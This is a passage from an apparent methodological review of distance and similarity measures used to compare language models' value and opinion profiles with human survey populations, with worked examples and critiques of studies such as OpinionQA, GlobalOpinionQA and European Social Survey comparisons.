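The cosines are all high, even for the reversed profile, because every rating is positive, so the arrows all point in roughly the same direction. They also depend on how the researcher codes the answers. If the six options run from −2.5 to 2.5 instead of from 1 to 6, R's cosine becomes 0.91 and P's falls to 0.78, so R overtakes P. Cosine therefore fails Stevens's test, even for ratings on an interval scale. It makes more sense for scores with a real zero, such as shares of a budget.

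Correlation passes that test but gives Q a perfect score. It would also give a perfect score to a model whose ratings differed by 0.002 instead of 0.2, even if those differences were only noise. Correlation is undefined for a flat profile, because the formula divides by the scatter, which is zero.

Some papers turn correlation into a distance by taking 1 − r. This can violate the triangle inequality, which says that the distance from x to z can't exceed the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z. If x and z each correlate 0.71 with y but have no correlation with each other, the distances through y add up to 0.58, while the distance from x to z is 1. The square root of 2(1 − r) satisfies the inequality because it is the Euclidean distance between the two profiles after both are given an elevation of zero and a scatter of one. It is a pseudometric because any two profiles with the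 same shape have a distance of zero, even if they differ in elevation or scatter.

In *A Comparison of Measures for Assessing Profile Similarity in Dyads*, Carlier, Karch and colleagues (2024) reviewed 88 measures and kept 43 after removing duplicates and those that often failed to give a usable number. They applied the 43 to five sets of emotion ratings and grouped those that gave similar results. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation fell into different groups in different datasets, so they advise against it and suggest Spearman's rank correlation instead. But P and Q still match T perfectly under Spearman's correlation.

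Their other suggestion, to calculate two very different measures and check whether the conclusion holds, seems more useful. Here it doesn't hold, because P and Q are more similar by Spearman's correlation, while R and S are more similar by the average gap per value. A researcher who reported only one of these would be presenting a result that depends on the choice of measure as a finding about the models.

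Euclidean distances are also hard to interpret because they have no natural upper limit. Budescu therefore divides the distance by the largest one possible. One version treats one profile as the standard and divides by the distance from it to the furthest possible profile. On a scale of 1 to 6, no profile can be more than 8.66 from T, so P, at 2.24, is 26 percent of the way to the furthest possible profile. For a population that rates everything 3.5, the limit is 5.59, and the same distance would be 40 percent of the way. This index is asymmetric, which suits a comparison where the population is the target and the model is being judged against it.

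### Centring

Centring subtracts a respondent's average rating from each of their scores, which removes elevation. The distance from P to T falls to zero, and the other three distances stay the same. Unlike correlation, centring keeps scatter, so Q is still 2.53 from T.

Centring scores removes elevation, which fits Schwartz's view that relative priorities guide behaviour. In its documentation of the Human Values Scale, GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends centred scores for any comparison of individuals' or groups' priorities. Centring corrects for differences in how people use the scale, so someone who agrees with every item no longer appears to hold every value strongly.

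The correction assumes that a person's average rating carries no information about their values. In *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, Borg and Bardi (2016) doubt this. Someone who gives every value a low score may really care less about all of them, and centring makes their scores identical to those of someone with the same priorities but much stronger convictions. If the average rating partly measures how much values guide a person's life, it should predict well-being. Borg and Bardi tested this on 54,673 people in 29 countries from the 2012 European Social Survey.

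People's average ratings correlated modestly with having a sense of direction in life (0.22) and feeling positive about themselves (0.24), but only at 0.07 with attending religious services. Centring also roughly halved the correlation between self-direction and a sense of direction, from 0.23 to 0.11. A tendency to agree with everything could explain part of this, since some of the well-being questions also asked people whether they agreed with a statement. That explanation is less convincing for health, which people rated from very bad to very good and which still had a correlation of 0.14 with the average rating.

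*Caveats of Non-Ipsatization of Basic Values*, a review of this debate, concludes that both centring scores and leaving them uncentred can cause bias. In its simulation, centring tended to increase bias when the values were positively correlated with one another. For language models, it seems best to report the elevation gap separately rather than discard it. Neither centred scores nor correlations can distinguish a model that gives low ratings because it denies having personal values from one that merely avoids the top of the scale.

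### Similarity that everyone shares

Two profiles can also look alike because nearly everyone has similar priorities. In the emotion data that Carlier and colleagues studied, most people reported more happiness than shame, so raw correlations were high for almost any pair of people. The same happens with values. On average, people in Borg and Bardi's European sample rated benevolence the most favourably of the ten values and power the least.

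For the five values in the example, the European averages (coded so that higher means more important) are 4.99 for benevolence, 4.66 for self-direction, 4.78 for security, 4.37 for tradition and 3.50 for power. This average profile has a correlation of 0.89 with T, compared with 0.9 for R. A model that had learned only what Europeans in general consider important would therefore correlate with T about as well as R does.

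Carlier and colleagues recommend removing such shared patterns before comparing profiles. Here, that means subtracting the European average for each value from both the target and the model, then correlating what remains. P's correlation with T stays at 1, R's falls to 0.83 and S's to 0.81. Q's falls from 1 to −0.39, mainly because of power, which T rates well below the European average and Q slightly above it. The corrected correlation measures whether the model shares what is distinctive about the target population. It shouldn't replace the plain comparison, because a model can also matter to a population through the values that everyone shares.

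### Correlated values and the choice of weights

City-block and Euclidean distance both add up gaps as if the values were unrelated. But people who care about tradition usually care about conformity too, so a list that includes both partly counts the same difference twice. In the extreme case, a questionnaire asks about one value under two names, which doubles that value's contribution to D².

Mahalanobis distance corrects for these overlaps. In matrix form, if x and y are the two profiles and C is the table of variances and covariances of the values, then

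D² = (x − y)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − y)

For two values with variance 1 and correlation c, and gaps a and b between the profiles, the squared Mahalanobis distance is (a² + b² − 2abc) / (1 − c²). Suppose that tradition and conformity have a correlation of 0.6. A model that is one point below the population on both is 1.12 away, while a model that is one point below on tradition and one point above on conformity is 2.24 away. The Euclidean distance is 1.41 in both cases. The second model has a larger Mahalanobis distance because few people combine low tradition with high conformity.

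Mahalanobis distance keeps elevation, scatter and shape, but it changes how much each contributes. It requires a table of correlations, C, and the result depends on whose correlations the researcher uses. Centred scores always add up to zero, so the last score is predictable from the others and C doesn't have the inverse that the calculation needs. Researchers can drop one value before calculating the distance, and the result is the same whichever value they drop.

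The best-known index of national cultural distance corrects for variance but not for correlation. Bruce Kogut and Harbir Singh introduced it in 1988 to study how foreign companies enter the American market. It compares countries on four dimensions that the psychologist Geert Hofstede had derived from surveys of IBM employees. These are power distance (the acceptance of inequality), individualism, masculinity and uncertainty avoidance. The index squares the gap on each dimension, divides it by the variance of that dimension across countries, and averages the four results:

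index = (1/4) × sum of (gap² / variance)

Dividing by the variance makes a gap count for more on a dimension where countries are usually similar. We can apply this to the running example using the variances in Borg and Bardi's European sample, although they describe differences between people, not between countries. People vary less in how they rate benevolence (a standard deviation of 0.81) than in how they rate power (1.11). On a Kogut-Singh-type index averaged over the five values, S is 0.54 from T and R is 0.35 from T, although their Euclidean distances from T are equal. The index gives more weight to unusual differences, but someone worried about models that seek power would want a gap on power to count for more than a gap on benevolence.

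Oded Shenkar criticised the index in 2001 for treating distance as symmetric and for assuming that every dimension matters equally. A Japanese company entering the United States, for example, may face different difficulties from an American company entering Japan. His point about dimensions also applies to lists of values, because weighting every value equally is still a choice of weights. In 2019 Palitha Konara and Alexander Mohr argued that researchers should stop using the index because it omits the square root, so it is a squared distance and exaggerates large differences. It also breaks the detour rule. If three countries score 1, 2 and 3 on one dimension, the squared distance between the outer two is 4, which is more than the total of 2 for going through the middle country.

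### Edwards's objection to a single number

R and S are equally far from T by nearly every measure above, but one of them overrates power and the other overrates self-direction. In the early 1990s, the management scholar Jeffrey Edwards criticized research on how well employees' values match their employers' for this problem. A single index of similarity combines gaps on different values into one number, so it doesn't show which value differs or in which direction. It also doesn't show whether the match itself matters or only one side's score.

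For example, suppose a researcher wants to test whether users trust a model more when its rating of power is closer to their own. The researcher might predict trust from the squared gap, (X − Y)², where X is the user's rating and Y is the model's. But if most users rate power low, the squared gap will also predict trust if users simply distrust models that rate power highly, whatever their own ratings.

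Edwards proposed estimating the two scores' effects separately with a regression:

trust = b₀ + b₁X + b₂Y + b₃X² + b₄XY + b₅Y²

Since (X − Y)² = X² − 2XY + Y², the squared-gap theory requires b₁ and b₂ to be zero, b₃ and b₅ to be equal, and b₄ to be −2 times b₃. The researcher can test whether the data meet these conditions. If users only dislike a high Y, b₂ will be negative and the terms in X will be close to zero.

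John Tisak and Carlla Smith defended difference scores in 1994, arguing that they are not inherently unreliable and that the difference is sometimes what a theory is about. In practice, the regression needs five terms for each value, or 95 for Schwartz's list of 19, which is too many to estimate from a few dozen models. It also treats each value separately, so it doesn't directly represent the shape of a whole profile. Finally, it needs an outcome to predict, and a researcher who only wants to describe how far a model is from a population has no such outcome.

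Edwards's objection is still a good reason to publish the signed gaps along with any distance. For R, the gaps are 0, 0, 0, −1 and 1. They fit on one line and show which scores differ and in which direction, which the distance of 1.41 does not.

### Distances on a cultural map

The Inglehart-Welzel map gives each country two scores, and researchers can place a language model on the same map. In *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024) did this for five OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. They gave the models the ten survey items behind the map, which cover topics such as the importance of God, trust in other people, national pride and whether abortion is justifiable. They converted the answers to map positions and calculated the Euclidean distance from each model to each of 107 countries and territories.

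All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Tao and colleagues also told the models to answer as someone from a particular country. For GPT-4 and the two later models, this brought the answers closer to that country's position for 71 to 81 percent of countries and territories. For the rest, it did not help or made the match worse.

Every model on a map of countries' values has a nearest country, however far away it is, so the distance matters as well as the country's name. Even a distance of zero is weak evidence of agreement, because each axis combines several answers, and differences in opposite directions can cancel out.

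In the running example, suppose one axis is self-direction minus the average of security and tradition, and the other is power minus benevolence. T's position is then (1.5, −4). A fifth model, U, has the same ratings as T except that it rates security 2 instead of 4 and tradition 5 instead of 3. The average of those two ratings is unchanged, so U is in the same place as T on the map. But its Euclidean distance from T on all five values is 2.83, twice that of R or S.

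Inglehart and Welzel's axes capture most of the differences between countries on the ten items, so this kind of cancelling is limited when comparing two countries. We can't assume the same for language models, because the axes summarise which answers go together in human societies, and a model might combine answers that no society combines, such as a high importance of God with complete acceptance of abortion. Researchers can check for this by also reporting the distance on the ten original answers. *Multilingual != Multicultural*, by Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, compares models with World Values Survey data through the distribution of answers, without using the map.

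### Profile distances for newer models

*ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) compared people and models on a longer list, the 56 specific values in an earlier Schwartz questionnaire. The study recruited 112 people in seven countries and tested five models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and a version of DeepSeek-R1. Each person read about an AI assistant in one of four settings, such as healthcare, and rated from −2 to 2 how far the assistant should align with each value. Shen and colleagues averaged the models' replies to eight differently worded versions of each question.

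The study rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and calculated the absolute gap for each value, as in a city-block distance. Most of DeepSeek-R1's gaps were below 0.1 when it was compared with people in Germany and above 0.1 when it was compared with people in India. The study also reduced each rating to agree or disagree and calculated F1, which measures how well two sets of yes-or-no labels match and has a maximum of 1. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average F1 across countries, at 0.529, and all five models scored lowest for India.

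Reducing ratings to two categories counts 0.49 and 0.51 as a mismatch but 0.51 and 1.00 as agreement, so the gaps are more informative than the F1 scores. But the gaps also include differences in elevation, the average level of each set of scores. People agreed with more of the 56 values than DeepSeek-R1 did, so some of the distance may come from the model's general tendency to disagree. Centring the scores would show how much. The national comparisons also rest on only four people per country in each setting. Participants rated the values an AI assistant should follow, which may differ from their own. Many thought that wealth and an exciting life were irrelevant to a machine.

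Shen and colleagues found differences on particular values that a single distance would have hidden. For example, people often endorsed national security, while the models largely rejected it.

In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) used profiles to adapt a model to individuals rather than to measure its distance from a country. They took 152 centred profiles of 19 values from a survey of 959 Americans and had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, give advice on dilemmas where values conflict. Another model then rated how strongly each piece of advice expressed the relevant values. When Llama had no information about the person, these ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.13 with the person's profile. Telling it which values in the dilemma mattered most and least to that person raised the correlation to 0.37, and additional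 training for each value raised it to 0.52. The match was still worst for people who ranked self-enhancement values, such as power, highest.

A rank correlation can't distinguish strong priorities from weak ones, so Poole and Jahanbakhsh added a second measure that compares how importance is distributed across the values. It also improved. But people who read a sample of the advice rated the targeted values only 0.19 points stronger than in the model's ordinary answers, on a scale from 1 to 6. Most of the improvement in rank correlation, from 0.13 to 0.37, may therefore reflect small changes in emphasis.

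## Comparing populations by their spread of answers

Average scores hide disagreement within a population. If half of the target population T rated tradition 1 and the other half rated it 5, a model that always answers 3 would match the average but agree with nobody. Distances between distributions of answers take this disagreement into account. Researchers usually calculate a distance for each question and average the distances over the questions.

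### Three distances between distributions

Total variation is the simplest of these distances. If a share pᵢ of one population and a share qᵢ of the other choose answer i, then

total variation = ½ × sum of |pᵢ − qᵢ|

This is the smallest share of one population that would have to change their answers for the two distributions to match.

The Jensen-Shannon distance compares each population with an equal mixture of the two, in which answer i has the share mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2:

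Jensen-Shannon distance = √(½ × sum of pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ × sum of qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ))

The quantity under the root is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Suppose someone tosses a coin to pick one of the two populations and then reports the answer of a random member. The divergence is the amount of information, in bits, that this answer gives about which population it came from. If the populations have no answers in common, a single answer identifies the population and the divergence is 1. Taking the square root turns the divergence into a metric. With natural logarithms, the largest possible distance is 0.83 instead of 1, so readers can compare results from two papers only if both used the same base.

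Both distances treat the answers as unordered categories. That suits a question such as "which country is the greatest threat to yours?", but on a scale from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly" it throws information away. The Wasserstein distance uses the order. It is the least total movement along the scale that turns one distribution into the other. Let P(k) and Q(k) be the shares of the two populations that chose answer k or a lower one. With N possible answers,

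normalised Wasserstein distance = (sum of |P(k) − Q(k)| for k from 1 to N − 1) / (N − 1)

The formula works because the difference between P(k) and Q(k) is the net share of people who have to cross the gap between answers k and k + 1. Adding up the crossings gives the total movement, and dividing by N − 1 makes the largest possible distance 1.

The table compares some invented groups on a five-point scale.

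| Groups compared | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 1, and all at 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| All at 1, and all at 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half at 1 and half at 5, and all at 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Half at 1 and half at 5, and all at 1 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.5 |

In the first two rows, only the Wasserstein distance reflects that 1 is closer to 2 than to 5. In the last two rows, it gives the same distance to a model that always answers 3, which nobody in the population chose, and a model that always answers 1, which half of them chose. Any other fixed answer would also get 0.5, because each step away from one half of the population is a step towards the other. Total variation and Jensen-Shannon both give a smaller distance to the model that always answers 1. A researcher who expects a population to be polarised should therefore report one of them alongside the Wasserstein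 distance.

The Wasserstein distance also assumes that the steps on the scale are equal, so it needs what Stevens calls an interval scale. The other two need only distinct categories. All three are metrics for a single question. Averaged over questions, they are pseudometrics for whole populations, because two populations can have the same spread of answers to every question and still differ in which answers tend to occur together.

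### The cultural fixation index

Geneticists use the fixation index to measure how much of a species' genetic variation lies between populations rather than within them. *Beyond Western, Educated, Industrial, Rich, and Democratic (WEIRD) Psychology* (Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues, 2020) applied the index to the World Values Survey, treating each question like a gene and each answer like a variant of that gene.

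For unordered answers, the index starts from the chance that two randomly chosen people give different answers, which is H = 1 − (sum of pᵢ²). Let H(within) be the average of this chance in the two populations, and H(total) the chance after merging them in equal parts. Then

fixation index = (H(total) − H(within)) / H(total)

Suppose 60 percent of one country and 40 percent of another agree with a statement. H is 0.48 in each country and 0.5 in the merged population, so the index is 0.02/0.5 = 0.04. If the shares are 72 and 28 percent, the index is 0.19.

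Muthukrishna and colleagues averaged the index over many questions and measured each country's distance from the United States, because psychologists have drawn so many of their samples from there. The distances run from under 0.05 for Canada to more than 0.2 for Egypt. The examples above show that 0.2 is a large disagreement on a yes-or-no question, even though the scale goes up to 1.

The fixation index reaches 1 only if everyone in each population gives the same answer and the two answers differ. Suppose one population is evenly divided between 1 and 2 on a five-point scale, and the other between 4 and 5. They have no answers in common, so total variation and Jensen-Shannon are both 1, but the fixation index is only 0.33. The index also breaks the detour rule, as squared distances do. If 40, 50 and 60 percent of people in three countries agree with a statement, the outer two countries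 are 0.04 apart, but their distances to the middle country add up to only 0.02.

The index is also hard to interpret for language models, because they often give nearly the same answer every time. If the shares of a population giving answers 1 to 5 are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, a model that always gives the population's most common answer, 3, has an index of 0.24 from it. That is comparable to the largest national distances from the United States, but it comes entirely from the model's lack of variety, so researchers should not read it as a cultural difference.

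### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

Two papers from 2023 introduced distances between distributions to the study of language models. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls of Americans. They measured the probabilities that nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs gave to the answer options, and compared these with the answers of the whole sample and of 60 demographic groups.

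Santurkar and colleagues' similarity score is 1 minus the normalised Wasserstein distance, averaged over questions. They chose Wasserstein because most of the answers are ordered. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer by this measure than one that answers "not at all", whereas total variation gives both models the same distance. Some answers don't fit on the scale, so they compared refusals separately and gave a final option such as "neither" the average position of the others.

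On most topics, the models matched the American public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. Models tuned with human feedback were relatively closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people than untuned models were. Every model represented people over 65, widowed people and Mormons poorly. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually brought its answers closer to that group's, but only modestly.

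The scores also show how much the spread of a model's answers matters. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a tuned model, leaned liberal, scoring 0.711 with very liberal Americans and 0.661 with very conservative ones. OpenAI's ada, a much older and simpler model, leaned slightly conservative, scoring 0.791 and 0.811 for the same two groups. Yet ada was closer to very liberal Americans than text-davinci-003 was. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that text-davinci-003 tended to give only the dominant view of certain groups. For example, its answers showed more than 99 percent approval for Joe Biden.

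A model can also score well without any information about the population. For the population with shares of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, a model that picks among the five answers at random scores 0.90 on this measure, while one that always gives the most popular answer scores 0.80. The high score for random answers may partly explain why the untuned models did well, and it suggests that researchers should publish that score alongside the models' scores.

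*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* extended the approach to other countries with the GlobalOpinionQA questions from Pew and the World Values Survey. It tested one Anthropic model and defined similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries.

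Asking how someone from a particular country would respond moved the answers closer to that country's opinions. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not have this effect, and the answers to the questions in Russian still resembled American opinion more than Russian opinion.

A model prompted to answer like people from a particular country can exaggerate their views. About 31 percent of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults is "morally unacceptable". The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8 percent by default and 73.9 percent when asked to answer as a Russian would. With that prompt, it gave "morally acceptable" a probability of only 0.5 percent, although 42.1 percent of Russians chose it. Prompting can reduce a model's distance from a country's answers even when the model overshoots them, so researchers should look at the distributions as well as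 the averages.

Jensen-Shannon suits this question, whose options also include "not a moral issue" and "depends on the situation". It is less suited to questions whose options run from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", because a model that is one step too moderate can get the same distance as one that takes the opposite view.

### Matching the distance to the question

Later studies kept the design and varied the distance measure and the system being tested. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) examined seven reward models, which score possible answers so that developers can train a language model to produce the higher-scoring ones. It used Wasserstein for OpinionQA questions with ordered answers and Jensen-Shannon for a second dataset with unordered answers.

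A reward model gives each answer a score r instead of a probability. Elle converted these scores into a distribution by giving each answer a share proportional to e^r. On the second dataset, similarity to the respondents as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930, depending mostly on the reward model. By contrast, the ranking of demographic groups from best to worst matched was fairly consistent across reward models on OpinionQA, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups alone, but only 0.05 for groups defined by US citizenship.

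Some of the variation in the overall scores may come from the conversion. If a reward model scores two answers 1 and 0, their shares are 73 and 27 percent. Doubling both scores doesn't change which answer the model prefers, but it makes the shares 88 and 12 percent, which alters the distance from any population. The ranking of groups seems more trustworthy than the overall scores. The best-matched people were Southerners with less formal education, quite unlike the groups that tuned language models had moved towards in OpinionQA. The two studies tested different systems, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a reason not to assume that reward models and tuned language models have the same leanings.

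*Mind the Gap: Pitfalls of LLM Alignment with Asian Public Opinion* (Shankar et al., 2026) compared models including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash with Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories. The models generally matched public opinion on broad social issues but misrepresented religious views, especially those of minorities. Prompts in local languages reduced the gaps but did not close them, a more favourable result than GlobalOpinionQA's.

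Shankar and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance, which is the square root of 1 − (sum of √(pᵢqᵢ)). Agreement between these two measures is a limited check, because both ignore the order of the answers. A result that depended on treating "agree" and "agree strongly" as completely different would appear with both measures.

Studies with few questions need particular care. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) used only one World Values Survey question, which asks people to rate the importance of God from 1 to 10. They gave three models 63 profiles of people in China, Slovakia and the United States, defined by country, sex, age and education, and had each model answer 100 times per profile. They used Slovakia in place of Poland, which was missing from the survey wave. The table gives the average normalised Wasserstein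 distances.

| Model | China | Slovakia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik (Poland) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Gemma 3 (United States) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3 (China) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

No model was closest to its home population, and the Chinese model was furthest from China. Czolgowski and Iyasele attribute the other two models' low distances from China partly to how concentrated the Chinese answers were. About 52 percent of Chinese respondents chose 1, and a model that keeps giving the same answer can match a concentrated population more easily than a divided one. In the United States, 39 percent chose 10, but a second group chose 1.

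Shape can't be the whole explanation. The Wasserstein distance is never smaller than the gap between the two averages, because shifting an average takes at least that much total movement. The Chinese average was 2.8, so a model that always answered 7 would be at least 4.2/9 = 0.47 away. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe Gemma as answering 7 for nearly every profile, but its reported distance from China is 0.199, so the description and the distance can't both be right. If the distance is correct, Gemma must have given much lower answers for Chinese people, which would show some knowledge of how secular China is.

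Their results also show why an average distance should be broken down by group. They trained Bielik further on answers to non-religious questions from the five groups it matched worst, all of them American. Its average distance from those groups on the question about God fell by 16.8 percent, but the five groups it matched worst were then all groups of elderly Chinese people.

### Closeness to a population and closeness to its members

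All the distances so far compare one distribution with another. Another approach is to compare the model with each person and average the results, which can rank two models in the opposite order.

This example uses the same five-point population, with shares of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and divides all distances by 4 so that they run from 0 to 1. One model always answers 3, and another gives each answer exactly as often as people do.

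| Model | Wasserstein distance from the population | Average distance from individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Always at 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Exact copy of the population | 0 | 0.30 |

The first model's answer is 0, 1 or 2 steps from each person's, with an average gap of 0.8 steps, or 0.20 of the scale. The second sometimes answers 1 to a person who chose 5, and its average gap is 1.2 steps, or 0.30. The copy scores worse because this calculation pairs its answers with people at random, while the Wasserstein distance pairs them to minimize total movement. The average distance from individuals is therefore never below the Wasserstein distance.

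The average distance from individuals isn't a metric either, since the population's distance to itself is 0.30 instead of zero. One remedy is the energy distance, which doubles the average distance between the model's answers and people's answers, then subtracts the average distance within each set of answers. The model that copies the population then gets 2 × 0.30 − 0.30 − 0.30 = 0, and the model that always answers 3 gets 2 × 0.20 − 0 − 0.30 = 0.10.

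The right comparison depends on how people will use the model. A model that copies the population's distribution of answers is better for simulating a survey. But a person who asks a chatbot for advice gets one answer, and the distance between that answer and their own view may matter more. A model that gives the median answer to every question always has the lowest average distance from individuals, so a good score on this measure may reflect a tendency to choose the middle of the scale.

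### Ten models and the European Social Survey

This problem affects one of the largest comparisons to date. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compares ten models with all 50,116 respondents to the 2023–24 round of the European Social Survey, from 29 European countries and Israel. The questions cover Schwartz's values, trust, climate change, gender equality and other subjects. Each model answered each question 20 times, and Wightman and colleagues kept its most frequent answer.

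For each person and question, the similarity score is

1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / (number of options)

They averaged this over the questions that every model had answered at least once, which excluded eight questions, mostly on controversial topics or particular institutions. Because they divided by the number of options instead of by one fewer, the score can't reach zero. On a six-option question, answers at opposite ends of the scale still score 1 − 5/6 = 0.17. The scores are therefore not directly comparable with OpinionQA's, even though both appear to run from 0 to 1.

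The models' average scores ranged from 0.581 for GPT-5.5 to 0.745 for Claude Opus 4.7. Differences between groups of people were smaller but followed similar patterns across models. Average similarity was highest in Sweden and lowest in Bulgaria, a gap of 0.09, or about half a step on a six-option question. Scandinavian and central European countries generally scored higher than Balkan and Baltic ones.

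Within the whole sample, people with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs were closer to the models. The gap between those most and least comfortable with their household income was 0.04. Muslims scored 0.035 below average, the lowest of any social group, and religious people generally scored lower than non-religious people. Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions on gender equality and homosexuality may partly explain this, since models that answered them usually supported equal rights.

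Countries differ in how many educated, wealthy or religious people they have, which could explain the national differences. To check, Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same social make-up. The spread between countries barely changed. For Claude Opus 4.7, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0205 to 0.0188.

The choice of questions made more difference. On the full set, a person's country predicted their similarity to a model at least as well as all 15 social characteristics together. On the 21 items that measure Schwartz's values, country mattered much less for most of the models, including those from OpenAI and DeepSeek. Wightman and colleagues think the wider set may partly capture a country's political climate and media. If so, when a study finds that models are far from a country, the distance may reflect the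 country's current opinions more than its values.

Wightman and colleagues also checked whether habits of answering could produce the group differences. In an appendix, they describe an artificial model that always chooses the exact centre of the scale. It holds no views, so its similarity to a group depends only on how far the members' answers are from the centre. Its similarity did differ between some groups, but the pattern was not the same as for the real models. They conclude that extreme answering doesn't explain their main findings, though it may contribute for some groups.

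This check supports the comparisons between groups more than the ranking of models. The appendix identifies Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large as models that tend towards middle answers, because their similarity to people fell clearly as people's answers became more extreme. The main text names Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large instead. These three models have the highest scores (0.745 for Opus 4.7, 0.708 for Mistral Large and 0.703 for Opus 4.6), which might reflect agreement with Europeans, a preference for middle answers, or both. Publishing the artificial model's overall score alongside theirs would help separate these explanations.

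Keeping only the most frequent answer creates another problem. A model that reproduced the population's distribution exactly would get the same score as one that always gave the population's most popular answer, so representing minority views does not raise a model's score. Wightman and colleagues warn against putting much weight on any single score. When they resampled the models' answers, the scores changed noticeably but the differences between groups remained stable, much as Elle had found for reward models.

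### Distances between clouds of value scores

Researchers can also compare distributions of whole value profiles instead of single answers. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for 106 models and about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. They converted answers to 242 questions into scores for Schwartz's ten values, so each person became a point in ten-dimensional space. Each model answered every question in 625 invented situations that varied in economic pressure, social norms, risk and hierarchy, which gave each model its own distribution of points.

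Zhang and colleagues then treated each cloud as a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to several dimensions, and calculated a version of the Wasserstein distance that squares each movement. For a single value, the result depends only on the averages and standard deviations:

distance² = (gap between averages)² + (gap between standard deviations)²

With ten values, let μ₁ and μ₂ be the lists of average scores, and C₁ and C₂ the tables of variances and covariances. The formula becomes

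distance² = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + trace(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁^½ C₂ C₁^½)^½)

where the trace is the sum of a table's diagonal entries. The first term measures how far apart the centres are, and the second how much the clouds differ in size and shape.

The Gaussian formula uses only the average and standard deviation, so it can miss polarisation. Suppose half of one population choose 2 and half choose 4, while in another, three quarters choose 3 and the rest divide evenly between 1 and 5. Both have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, so the Gaussian distance between them is zero, but the normalised Wasserstein distance between the actual distributions is 0.25. The approximation probably causes less error for scores that average many questions, since their distributions tend to be closer to a bell curve.

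The largest distance between any two countries was 0.484, and most models were further than that from their closest country. Differences between the centres of the models' and people's answers accounted for about 92 percent of the squared gap between them. The models' answers were also less varied. Of the 21 models Zhang and colleagues examined in more detail, 11 had less total variance than any country.

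The study concludes that language models occupy a narrow region outside the range of human societies. This result is hard to interpret, partly because the models were asked to imagine being under economic or social pressure, while survey respondents answered as themselves. The invented situations may have caused part of the gap.

The scores also include elevation, the average level of a profile. If a model scored 0.15 higher than a country on all ten values, their priorities would be identical, but they would be 0.47 apart, almost as far as the two most distant countries are from each other. Centring the scores would show how much of the distance comes from elevation.

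It also matters whether models are compared with countries or with individuals. National averages are much closer together than individuals are, because averaging cancels out personal differences. Zhang and colleagues give 0.527 as the average distance between humans, which is more than the largest distance between countries. Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.608 from the global human average, GPT-5 was 0.974 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.505, while the small model Hunyuan 7B was 0.410. Some models that are unlike any country may therefore be no more unusual than many people.

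The most serious doubt is about the ten scores. The World Values Survey questions were not written to measure Schwartz's ten values, so Zhang and colleagues used five language models to classify each question by the values it reflects, and accepted the majority classification. The researchers treated a classification as highly reliable when all five models agreed.

The five models' agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because language models learn from similar text and can make the same mistake. In one of the study's examples, a question about how important friends are in the respondent's life, all five chose stimulation and conformity. By Schwartz's definitions, the obvious choice is benevolence, which concerns the welfare of people close to oneself. Stimulation and conformity are also as far apart as two values can be on his circle. At least four of the five models were among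 those whose values the study measured.

As a result, anyone who calls friends very important gets a higher score for both novelty and obedience. This casts doubt on the finding that stimulation is the top value of most of the leading commercial models. The distances are somewhat more robust, because Zhang and colleagues scored people and models by the same rules, so identical answers would have produced identical scores. But the assignments still determine how much each question counts, and a question assigned to two values counts twice. Comparing the distribution of answers to each of the 242 questions directly would show whether the models are still outside the human range without these assignments.

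## Comparing the relations among values

The distance that Zhang and colleagues used for whole value profiles partly reflects how people's scores on different values are connected, but the result depended mostly on average scores. Researchers interested in these connections need to compare them separately.

In each of the two towns described earlier, half the residents care about security and half care about tradition, so any distance between the towns that compares one question at a time is zero. But in the first town the same half cares about both, while in the second nobody cares about both. A party that appeals only to people who care about both could win half the votes in the first town and none in the second.

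When exactly half the people in a town care about each value, the correlation between the answers is four times the share who care about both, minus 1. The correlation is 1 in the first town, where half care about both, and −1 in the second, where no one does. If a quarter cared about both, it would be 0, and knowing one answer would not help predict the other.

### Correlation matrices

A correlation matrix lists the correlation between every pair of values. Ten values have 45 pairs, and the 19 in Schwartz's refined theory have 171. One way to compare two matrices is to calculate the correlation between their matching entries. Another is to calculate the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared difference between those entries.

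The table compares three invented models with an invented population.

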